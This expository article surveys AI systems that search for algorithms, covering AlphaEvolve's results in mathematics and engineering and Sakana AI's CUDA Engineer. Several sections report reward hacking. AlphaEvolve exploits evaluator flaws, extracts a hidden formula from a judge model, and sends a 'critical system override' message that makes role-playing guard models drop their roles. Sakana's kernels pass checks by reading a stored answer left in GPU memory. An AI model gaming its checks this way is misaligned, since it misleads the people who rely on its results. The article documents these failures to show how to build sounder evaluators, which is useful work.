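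Perminov writes that algorithms found by AI often contain large integers, fractions or complex numbers, which make them run more slowly on hardware. He prefers coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, and the best known algorithms for 374 of the 680 sizes now use only those.

For 4 × 4 matrices, the records are still 48 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic and 47 modulo 2. For 3 × 3 matrices, 23 is still the best known in any arithmetic. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 is the minimum modulo 2, so the flip-graph walks could not have gone lower in that arithmetic. For arithmetic in general, the lower bound is still 19. Researchers have turned to reducing the number of additions instead. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026), which presents a large collection of 23-multiplication algorithms, cites a series of them that use 60, 58, 56, 55 and finally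 52 additions.

AlphaEvolve also had a small part in lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication. For 40 years, every improvement had come from the laser method, a technique that derives algorithms indirectly. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, applied this method by solving an optimisation problem with about seven million variables. Any solution that meets the constraints proves an upper bound on the exponent, so poor optimisation can weaken the bound but not make it false. One quantity in the problem had no exact formula, so the researchers replaced it with an upper limit, which could only loosen the bound.

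In August 2026, Dupont and colleagues reported that their own optimiser lowered the previous bound, 2.371339, by about 0.000097, and that AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimiser lowered it by a further 0.000065, to 2.371177. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound to 2.371159.

That same month, OpenAI released an AI proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof abandons the laser method for a different way of combining tensors. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, show how strong the new idea is even on a simple tensor that Strassen studied in the 1980s. For every whole number n, it gives

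exponent ≤ 3 log(n + 1) / log(2n).

With n = 3 this is about 2.321, which already improves on the laser method by 0.05. The rest of the argument applies the idea to tensors that describe polynomial multiplication. Doğan and colleagues simplified the proof, extended it from complex numbers to every field, and supplied a version for the proof checker Lean.

On November 24, OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) says that its author had not thought of the possibility of such a proof a month earlier.

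AlphaEvolve's evaluator could reward only better solutions to the optimisation problem it was given, and those solutions lowered the exponent by a few hundred-thousandths, while the large gain came from replacing that problem with a different one. The exponent doesn't determine how many multiplications small matrices need, so the 48-multiplication result remains a separate record.

### Scheduling jobs in data centres

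Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of one, it can't take more jobs, and whatever is left of the other is stranded.

The task resembles the online bin packing that FunSearch worked on, but with two kinds of size. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that scores each available machine for a job. If c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory, the evolved score is

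−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so a machine scores higher when the job would use similar fractions of its free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, both ratios are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 processors and 64 gigabytes free, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. The job would leave this second machine with 48 gigabytes but only one processor free. The first two terms give higher scores to emptier machines, which is the opposite of best fit.

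The evaluator ran each function in a simulator of Google's data centres, using past workloads. The researchers then compared the best function with the existing rule on more recent workloads not used in the search. The new function did better, and they installed it across all of Google's data centres. Later measurements confirmed the simulation results. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average and had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

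Borg first selects the machines that can run a job, and the function only ranks them, so a bad function could have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues preferred the function to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because it was readable code that engineers could understand, predict and debug.

The scheduling result has the strongest evidence of the four engineering results. FunSearch's Weibull rule failed on other kinds of list, but Google's scheduler handles jobs from the same stream that supplied the training data, and the gain appeared in real use as well as in the simulator.

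### A kernel for training Gemini

A kernel that multiplies large matrices on a TPU divides them into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip and compiler. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real TPUs.

AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided the work, not the calculation itself, so every tile size gave the same answer and a candidate couldn't appear fast by computing less. To check that a rule worked beyond the shapes it was scored on, the researchers collected shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half to the search, and kept the other half for testing.

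The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Google uses it in production. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days instead of several months of engineering, although the announcement gives the human effort as weeks.

Neither safeguard protects against timing errors, and Novikov and colleagues don't describe how they timed the candidates. Noise like that in the AlphaTensor measurements can shift a result by several percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a 23% gain across many shapes. If engineers measured the 1% gain on real training runs, those runs provide a further check independent of the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues don't mention an expert review of the rule before Google began using it. A review mattered less here than for a rewritten kernel, because a bad rule could only slow training.

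### A circuit in a TPU

AlphaEvolve also worked on an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit's design, which was written in Verilog, a hardware description language. The aim was to reduce its area and power consumption without changing what it computes.

AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits from a circuit. Nobody can fix a circuit once the chip is made, so Google required the change to pass what Novikov and colleagues call robust verification methods. TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google then included it in an upcoming chip.

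Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the saving. They report that the software that turns Verilog into a physical circuit had independently found the same improvement, so the chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve, although finding such a change early can still help designers.

A year later, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, spoke of a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. That description doesn't seem to fit the simple change of 2025, so he may have meant a later circuit.

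### An attention kernel

The last task gave AlphaEvolve the most freedom. The goal was to speed up FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, the central operation of a transformer. A compiler translates such a program through several intermediate forms before it reaches the chip. Engineers rarely edit these forms by hand, because they exist mainly for debugging and the compiler has already optimised them. AlphaEvolve edited them directly, for one configuration of a model that Google runs on GPUs, and the score was the running time.

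AlphaEvolve made the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues present this as a demonstration and don't say that Google deployed it.

Because AlphaEvolve could change the calculation itself, a faster program could give wrong results. During the search, the evaluator ran each candidate and the original code on random inputs and compared the results. This test could miss errors that occur only on rare inputs. At the end, human experts confirmed that the winning program was correct for all possible inputs.

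The random inputs therefore only had to be good enough to guide the search, and the experts had to examine just one program. This works if the winning program is sound. If the random inputs had missed some errors and most of the programs in the search had come to exploit that, the experts could have rejected the winner, but the search would still have been wasted. The experts also reviewed the program for correctness, and Novikov and colleagues again don't describe how they made sure the timings were accurate.

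### Use in 2026

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on its uses. Google had also begun offering it to other companies. The report gives these figures, among others:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Finding feasible settings for a power grid | success rate up from 14% to over 88% |
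| Predicting the risk of natural disasters | 5% higher accuracy |
| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | one-tenth of the previous error |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Compiling software | almost 9% less storage space |
| Training a model at the payments company Klarna | twice the speed |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |
| Molecular simulation at Schrödinger | about four times the speed |

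Google DeepMind doesn't describe the tests behind any of these figures. Some would be easy to verify, since anyone with the list of stops can check a delivery route and add up its length. But the size of an improvement also depends on the baseline, which Google DeepMind describes only in general terms, such as FM Logistic's "previous heavily optimized solutions". Training speed could have doubled because of a remarkable discovery or because the starting point was slow. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than the 0.7% from scheduling, for which Novikov and colleagues published the function and explained how they tested it.

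Published research appears to support two items for which the report gives no figures. One is a set of improved bounds for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of places. Georgiev and colleagues cite a paper that used AlphaEvolve to show that finding a route close to the shortest is hard, even when the allowed gap is wider than in earlier results. The other is cryptography for user privacy, probably the work in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, which concerns calculations on data that stay encrypted. In that work, the system compiled and scored each new program, and only correct programs with high scores could enter the database.

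## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

In January 2025 the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano began testing AlphaEvolve with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind. They took up a new problem every day or two and had tried 67 by late May, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues published the results that November, including the failures and the cases in which AlphaEvolve exploited their scoring code. After a few of these exploits, they rewrote the evaluator and reran the same system on the same problem. This comes closer to isolating the evaluator's effect than comparing systems such as AlphaTensor and FunSearch, which differ in many ways besides their evaluators.

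The problems, some with known answers and some open, came from the literature on analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most of them, the goal was to find the best possible value of some quantity, so a construction could prove a bound on one side. AlphaEvolve is well suited to such problems, so its success rate on them doesn't show how well it would do in mathematics generally.

### Searching for objects and for formulas

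For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues used a "search mode", in which each candidate program is itself a search method, as in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. The evaluator gives the program the best construction so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best construction it reaches. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of objects. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early on, and those that make fine adjustments later. The final object may come from a long chain of such programs, which makes the search hard to interpret.

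In generalizer mode, a program must produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. The aim is for the language model to find the pattern in good solutions for small n.

This worked on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy construction for an n × n grid uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 here. When n is a perfect square, as 2025 is, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112. AlphaEvolve found programs that reach this minimum for perfect squares, though it could not prove that fewer tiles are impossible. The prompt asked for a construction for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, and results on other sizes were uneven.

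### Small improvements at low cost

By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. The improvements were small. Some of the matched results were already optimal, and in some of these cases the language model probably reproduced the answer from its training data. When the best function for an inequality was the familiar bell curve, AlphaEvolve often proposed it almost immediately.

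Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. For one of the easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower. On a harder problem, the small model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

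Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of the results, while the team needed a day or two and often had no expertise in the field. Expertise still helped a great deal. In one problem, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running sum of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never goes above 2 or below −2, for every d. AlphaEvolve reached length 200 on its own and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

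Other researchers soon beat some of AlphaEvolve's records. AlphaEvolve raised a bound on the sizes of sum and difference sets from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and two later papers raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original mathematical construction. On another problem, AlphaEvolve raised a bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and two mathematicians independently reached 0.9016. AlphaEvolve then reached 0.961 after the team ran it for several more hours.

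### Kakeya sets, from pattern to formal proof

AlphaEvolve's construction for the finite field Kakeya problem led to a formal proof. Each point in the problem has three coordinates, which are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic done modulo a prime p. A line consists of the p points reached by starting at one point and repeatedly adding a fixed step. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to find one that uses as few of the p³ points as possible.

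Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets, suitably scaled, over many large primes. One of the resulting constructions works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The construction contains the point (x, y, z) if at least one of these conditions holds:

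- y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both in S.
- x = 0 and y + z² is in S.
- x = 0 and z = 0.

To see that this is a Kakeya set, take any direction of the form (1, a, b). A line in that direction consists of the points (x, c + ax, d + bx) for some c and d. On this line, the two expressions in the first condition are

x² + (a + b)x + (c + d + g) and x² + (a − b)x + (c − d + g).

Some choice of c and d always makes these equal to (x + (a + b)/2)² and (x + (a − b)/2)². Both are then squares for every x, so the set contains the whole line. For a direction (0, a, 1), the second condition supplies the line of points (0, a²/4 + at, t), because y + z² = (t + a/2)² is a square for every t. The third condition supplies a line for the only remaining direction, (0, 1, 0).

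Finding the exact size is harder. There are (p + 1)/2 squares, so the first condition alone gives p((p + 1)/2)² points, or roughly p³/4, but the three conditions overlap. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived a formula for the size and a proof:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

They tested such formulas against the actual sizes for several primes. The test can be done by hand for p = 5, where S = {0, 1, 4}. Each of the four layers with x ≠ 0 contains 3 × 3 = 9 points and the layer x = 0 contains 17, for a total of 53. The formula also gives 31.25 + 21.875 − 0.125 = 53.

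A formula that is correct for a few primes may be wrong for others, and Deep Think's proof, written in ordinary mathematical language, could contain a mistake. So for one of the constructions, another Google system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a formal one that the proof checker Lean could verify. This was feasible because the argument, though long, was elementary. The mathematical gain was slight, since the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and left only the smaller ones unspecified.

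In four dimensions the size depends on elliptic curves, whose number of points modulo p varies irregularly from one prime to the next. Deep Think could give the leading terms and a bound on the error, but no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand, as they did the proof in five dimensions.

Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, reports that he and his collaborators first thought the four-dimensional construction was a clear improvement, but later found essentially the same construction in a paper by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it may have been in the training data of AlphaEvolve's language model. The new proof still gave a more precise estimate of the construction's size.

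### How AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call the "cheating phenomenon" in the first problem they tried, which asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration. AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that made the estimates wrong and earned an impossibly high score.

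For similar problems, the team allowed only step functions with steps of equal width. The overlap of such a function with a shifted copy changes linearly between shifts of whole steps, so computing it at those shifts gives its exact minimum or maximum. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the earlier bounds on all the similar problems. The team had also switched to search mode by then, so the improvements can't be attributed to the new evaluator alone. They did not return to the first problem.

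A cleaner comparison is the problem of how few triangles a large graph can have if a given fraction of its pairs of points are joined. Alexander Razborov had already found the exact answer, a curve showing the smallest possible fraction of triples that form triangles for each fraction of joined pairs. AlphaEvolve had to approximate this curve with 100 graphs, each plotted as one point. The first evaluator connected neighboring plotted points with straight lines and gave higher scores for less area under the lines.

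The mistake was to join the points with straight lines. A graph can have half its pairs joined and no triangles, and another can have two-thirds of its pairs joined and 2/9 of its triples forming triangles. Halfway between them, at 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle fraction of about 0.111. The true minimum there is about 0.119, so the true curve bulges above the line and no graph can reach the line. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and it scored better than the exact answer.

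The repaired evaluator uses only bounds that follow from each graph. Removing edges never creates triangles, so a graph's triangle fraction is also an upper bound for every smaller fraction of joined pairs. Adding edges raises the triangle fraction by at most three times the increase in the fraction of joined pairs. At 7/12, the first graph gives a bound of 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 and the second gives 2/9 ≈ 0.222. The evaluator uses the smaller bound, 0.222, instead of the earlier 0.111. With enough well-chosen graphs, the bound can come close to the true curve but never fall below it. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct answer.

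Numerical tolerance caused a similar failure in a problem from Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The team used AlphaEvolve to look for a counterexample. Tao writes that the first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve "promptly placed many of the points in virtually the same location". If four vertices lie within a billionth of each other, their distances from any other vertex differ by at most a billionth.

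The team then rescaled every polygon to the same diameter and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the vertices together now made the score worse. AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

Another weakness was testing a condition such as positivity only at sample points. For example, the function (x − 0.505)² − 0.00001 is positive at every multiple of 0.01 but negative at 0.505. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding, or interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper limits for a quantity. On the interval from 0.50 to 0.51, the squared term lies between 0 and 0.000025, so the function lies between −0.00001 and 0.000015. Because the lower limit is negative, the evaluator can't certify that the function is positive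 and should reject it.

In a problem about functions that must not be negative beyond a certain point, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. They describe the fast one as leaky. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use exact fractions and extra precision.

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions. It could have exploited an evaluator that checked only those positions by letting the sofa pass through a wall between one position and the next. To prevent this, the team's evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area of the best possible sofa. In a three-dimensional version,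 it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier design.

### Language models as judges

Two further experiments used a language model inside the evaluator. In one, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function, and they could ask a second language model simple questions about it for a penalty. Testing each program took hundreds of calls, so Georgiev and colleagues used a very cheap model to answer the questions. They told it never to reveal the function, but AlphaEvolve found ways to get the model to state the formula by asking whether the function was periodic. Among the best programs, the search then favored those that extracted the formula quickly. The team stopped the leak by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes", but many of the answers were still wrong.

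The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies, and one whose honesty depends on the question. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. But cheap language models played the guards, and they made mistakes on questions about what they would say if asked something else, so the strategy averaged only $83.

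AlphaEvolve tried simpler wordings, which raised the average to $94. It then began telling the guards to drop their roles. The winning message, which earned the full $110, included the claim that "a critical system override is now in effect" and an order to tell the truth. The evaluator let candidates change the guards' behavior. It also gave a correct solution a low score, so the search could still raise its score after solving the puzzle. Using a short program to apply the guards' rules would have fixed both faults, but the questions would then have needed a fixed format.

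### Scores that show how close

Mathematicians have proved that seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. A search for such an arrangement could score each candidate by counting the pairs that touch. If the radius is 1, two cylinders touch when their central axes are exactly 2 apart, which almost never happens by chance. A pair with axes 2.01 apart would score the same as a pair 5 apart, so the search would get almost no guidance.

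Georgiev and colleagues instead summed (2 − distance)² over every pair. A distance of 2.01 adds 0.0001 to this error and a distance of 5 adds 9, so the score shows which small changes help. AlphaEvolve reduced the total to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. The original computations took about four months of processor time for one arrangement and one month for another, but they produced a proof, which AlphaEvolve did not.

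An approximate solution with an error of 10⁻²³ is not a proof until someone shows that an exact solution exists close to it. The team could do this for kissing numbers, so AlphaEvolve's construction of 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, is proven. For spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere with certain averaging properties, the team accepted any error below 10⁻⁸ and left the proofs for later, so those new records are very likely correct but unproven.

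Graded scores can also reward the wrong candidates. Nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where numerical errors might make them appear to touch, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie within a cube of side length 100. In other problems, a trivial answer scored almost as well as a real discovery would. For example, one conjecture is that no graph of a certain kind can score below a fixed limit, and trivial graphs reach that limit exactly. The team had to penalize candidates that resembled these trivial graphs.

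A nearly perfect score may not mean that a solution exists. Erdős and George Szekeres conjectured that any 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex polygon with k sides. AlphaEvolve looked for counterexamples by minimizing the number of such polygons, so a counterexample would score zero. For every k up to 8, it got the number down to one. For k up to 6, one is the minimum, because mathematicians have proved the conjecture in those cases.

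These evaluators all measured the candidates they were given, but a correct measurement does not always answer the mathematical question. In a problem about sets of numbers with few different sums and products, AlphaEvolve found sets modulo primes near a billion that seemed to beat the known growth rate. The measurements were correct, but the problem concerns sets that grow without limit. The team concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear as they grew.

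### A faster checker and a slow final test

Checking a construction exactly can take so long that the search can try very few. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) met this problem in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, where they used AlphaEvolve to study how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems such as MAX-4-CUT. The task in MAX-4-CUT is to divide the points of a graph into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. The researchers wanted to prove that even getting close to the maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can do it for all graphs unless P = NP.

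Such proofs often use gadgets, which translate small pieces of a problem known to be hard into pieces of the new one. One classic gadget replaces a condition on three variables with ten simpler conditions. If the original condition holds, seven of the ten can hold at once, and otherwise at most six can. The size of this gap helps determine how strong the theorem is. A gadget is finite, but the rest of the proof extends it to problems of every size, which *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) calls lifting.

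AlphaEvolve found gadgets that gave these results:

| Problem | NP-hard to get within this factor of the best | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-4-CUT | 0.987 | 0.9883 |
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.9649 | 0.9412 |
| Travelling salesman, with distances obeying the triangle inequality | 111/110 | 117/116 |

A lower number is a stronger result for the cut problems, so the MAX-3-CUT bound was not a record, although it was the best from a gadget of this type. For the travelling salesman problem, where a higher number is stronger, the researchers first had to reorganize the existing proof by hand so that an evaluator could score a gadget separately from the rest of the proof.

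The MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 points, so checking it by brute force can mean trying up to 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to divide them into groups. Nagda and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve to write a faster checker, and scored each version by the size of the largest gadgets it could check in an average of one second.

Because this score rewarded speed, a checker could score well by skipping necessary work. To guard against this, the researchers compared each checker's answers with known ones on a varied set of test graphs and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either safeguard alone let incorrect checkers through, but human inspection suggested that the two together were enough. Brute force was too slow for the largest test graphs, so their known answers came from earlier evolved checkers, and a mistake could have passed from one generation to the next.

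The final checkers were about 10,000 times as fast as brute force for the largest gadgets. The MAX-4-CUT checker ruled out families of divisions that could not beat the best one found so far. It took about a second to score a gadget with 19 points, so brute force would have taken roughly three hours.

Nagda and colleagues tested the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, which was practical because there were only a few. An error in a fast checker could therefore have sent the search in the wrong direction, but it could not have produced a false theorem. The one error they acknowledge was in an earlier version of a human-written proof of a separate result about random graphs.

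Fast, exact checking did not always lead to success. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, and a computer can check one almost instantly. AlphaEvolve failed to find one of size 668, then the smallest size with no known example. It also failed at size 428, although a solution had been public since 2005.

### What the Unique Games proof changes

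The gadget theorems don't assume the Unique Games Conjecture, so they remain true now that OpenAI has proved it. But the conjecture leads to stronger bounds for both cut problems. Nagda and colleagues noted in 2025 that even with the conjecture, nobody knew the exact limits of approximation for three or four groups. But their bounds can be beaten without knowing the exact limits. In 2008 the computer scientist Prasad Raghavendra proved that, if the conjecture holds, any graph on which a standard method overestimates the best cut gives a hardness bound equal to the true maximum divided by the estimate.

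For MAX-4-CUT, five points with every pair joined give a stronger bound than AlphaEvolve's 0.987. Two of the points must share a group, so at most 9 of the 10 edges can run between groups. The standard method, which represents the points as vectors, gives an estimate of 15/16 of the edges, so the bound is 0.9 ÷ 0.9375 = 0.96. For MAX-3-CUT, four points with every pair joined give 5/6 ÷ 8/9 = 0.9375, which also beats the earlier record of 0.9412.

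Raghavendra's theorem covers problems where the goal is to satisfy as many local conditions as possible at once. The travelling salesman problem is not one of these, so the theorem does not supersede the bound of 111/110.

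## Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer and its false speedups

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025, three months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. Both systems use the same basic loop. The CUDA Engineer applies it to GPU kernels and scores them by speed, as AlphaEvolve later did with FlashAttention. Sakana reported kernels up to 100 times as fast as the code they replaced. By 24 February it had apologised because its evaluation harness had accepted kernels that did not do the calculation.

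### From PyTorch to CUDA

Many researchers build neural networks with PyTorch, a Python library. When a program calls a PyTorch operation, such as a matrix multiplication, PyTorch runs a ready-made GPU program called a kernel. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels. A custom kernel can be faster than the ready-made ones, especially if it combines several operations. For example, a network might add two tables of numbers and then replace every negative sum with zero. PyTorch normally uses one kernel for the addition, writes the sums to the GPU's main memory, and reads them back for the second step. A fused kernel does both steps at once, which avoids that write and read.

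*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system automates this work. A language model first rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all the network's parameters as inputs. A model then makes up to ten attempts to translate the function into CUDA. If a kernel fails to compile or gives wrong results, the system summarises the error for the next attempt.

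The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark with 100 basic operations (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2) and 50 complete networks (level 3). The system produced kernels that passed its correctness test for 229 of the 250 tasks.

It then evolved these kernels for speed, writing four new ones in each of ten rounds. Each prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the test, sorted from slowest to fastest, along with measurements of where they spent their time. Four language models took turns proposing kernels. The system could also search an archive for good kernels from similar tasks and add them to the prompt. The whole process took less than two hours and cost about $15 per kernel.

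Some of the improvements are easy to understand. For the image-recognition network ResNet-18, the first working version still called PyTorch's convolution routines and was only 4% faster than the original. The search then fused an addition with the step that sets negative numbers to zero, and after further changes the network ran 1.44 times as fast.

### The harness and the claim

The harness ran the PyTorch reference and the candidate on the same random inputs and compared their outputs, allowing for small rounding errors. If the outputs matched, it timed both programs and divided the reference's time by the candidate's. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEngineer*, worked out from Sakana's released scripts that the correctness test used only five random inputs.

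In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana claimed "speedups as high as 10—100x faster than native and compiled kernels in PyTorch". Native PyTorch runs one operation after another, while compiled PyTorch first passes the program through the library's optimiser, which can also fuse operations but sometimes makes simple programs slower. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

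Even by Sakana's figures, the typical gain was far smaller. The revised report by Lange and colleagues gives a median speedup over native PyTorch of 1.34x for all 250 tasks, and 1.52x for the 186 on which the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch.

### An answer left in memory

The best-known exploit depended on how PyTorch manages memory. When a program no longer needs a table of numbers, PyTorch marks the table's block of GPU memory as free without erasing it, and often reuses the block for the next request of the same size. A kernel's code usually requests space for its output without clearing it, since the kernel is supposed to overwrite every entry.

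The harness ran the reference first, so the right answer could still be in a freed block of memory when the candidate allocated its own. The harness keeps one copy of the reference's output for the comparison, but the reference may leave another in freed memory. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The PyTorch code multiplies them, then clears everything above the diagonal and stores the result in a second block. The product already has zeros there, so both blocks contain the same numbers.

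If A has rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and B has rows (4, 0) and (5, 6), then the product AB has rows (4, 0) and (23, 18).

| Step | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| The reference multiplies A and B | 4, 0, 23, 18 | |
| It clears the entries above the diagonal | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 |
| It returns the second block, and PyTorch frees the first | 4, 0, 23, 18 (free) | 4, 0, 23, 18 |
| The candidate requests space and receives the first block | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 |
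| The candidate writes nothing | 4, 0, 23, 18 | 4, 0, 23, 18 |
| The harness compares the two blocks | match | match |

A candidate that writes nothing passes this test and takes almost no time. One that calculates a few entries correctly and skips the rest also passes. Neither more random inputs nor a stricter limit on rounding errors would catch these candidates, because the reference leaves the correct answer in memory for every input.

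Such an exploit can arise by accident, without a language model planning it. A kernel with an ordinary mistake, such as starting too few of the GPU's parallel threads, can leave most of its output unwritten. The harness would record this kernel as correct and extremely fast, and the search would then include it in later prompts as the best example so far. The same mistake could spread to similar tasks through the archive.

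Sakana had already seen a similar problem. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company discarded some early results before the launch because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Any changes Sakana made then still left the system a way to reach the stored answer.

### How outsiders found it

Sakana had published its kernels, so other people could run them. Outside testers found that one kernel, which Sakana had listed as 150 times as fast as PyTorch, was actually about three times slower. It passed the correctness test when the reference ran first and failed when the kernel ran first. A correct kernel gives the same output in either order, so swapping the order exposed the problem. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the exploit.

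Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the result was implausible because such simple CUDA code had no chance of beating the heavily optimised routines that PyTorch calls. In his view, the figure alone should have prompted a search for a mistake.

A rough calculation supports him. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 32-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations. At the standard 32-bit rate of an Nvidia H100, the GPU that Sakana used, this takes about 2 milliseconds. A program 150 times as fast would finish in 14 microseconds, but just reading the two matrices from the GPU's main memory and writing the result takes about 60 microseconds.

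In Sakana's revised report, the best kernel for multiplying ordinary square matrices runs at only 0.41 times the speed of PyTorch. Lange and colleagues write that matrix multiplication was hard to improve.

In a statement that Halfacree quotes, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". It added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had made the harness more robust, promised a revised paper, and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

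The revised report describes the problem more mildly, saying the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases". It also says the researchers checked their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for exploitative or trivial code. Later tests cast doubt on both statements.

### Testing the released kernels again

Guo and colleagues retested Sakana's released kernels for the basic operations with KernelBench's public evaluation code, on an H100. They also rebuilt the CUDA Engineer from its description and ran the search again without the memory exploit. The first column below gives the figures in Sakana's revised report:

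| Level 1 tasks | Sakana's figures | Released kernels, retested | Search repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over native PyTorch | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Median for successful tasks only | 1.52 | 1.66 | 2.94 |
| Successful tasks | 63 | 22 | 49 |
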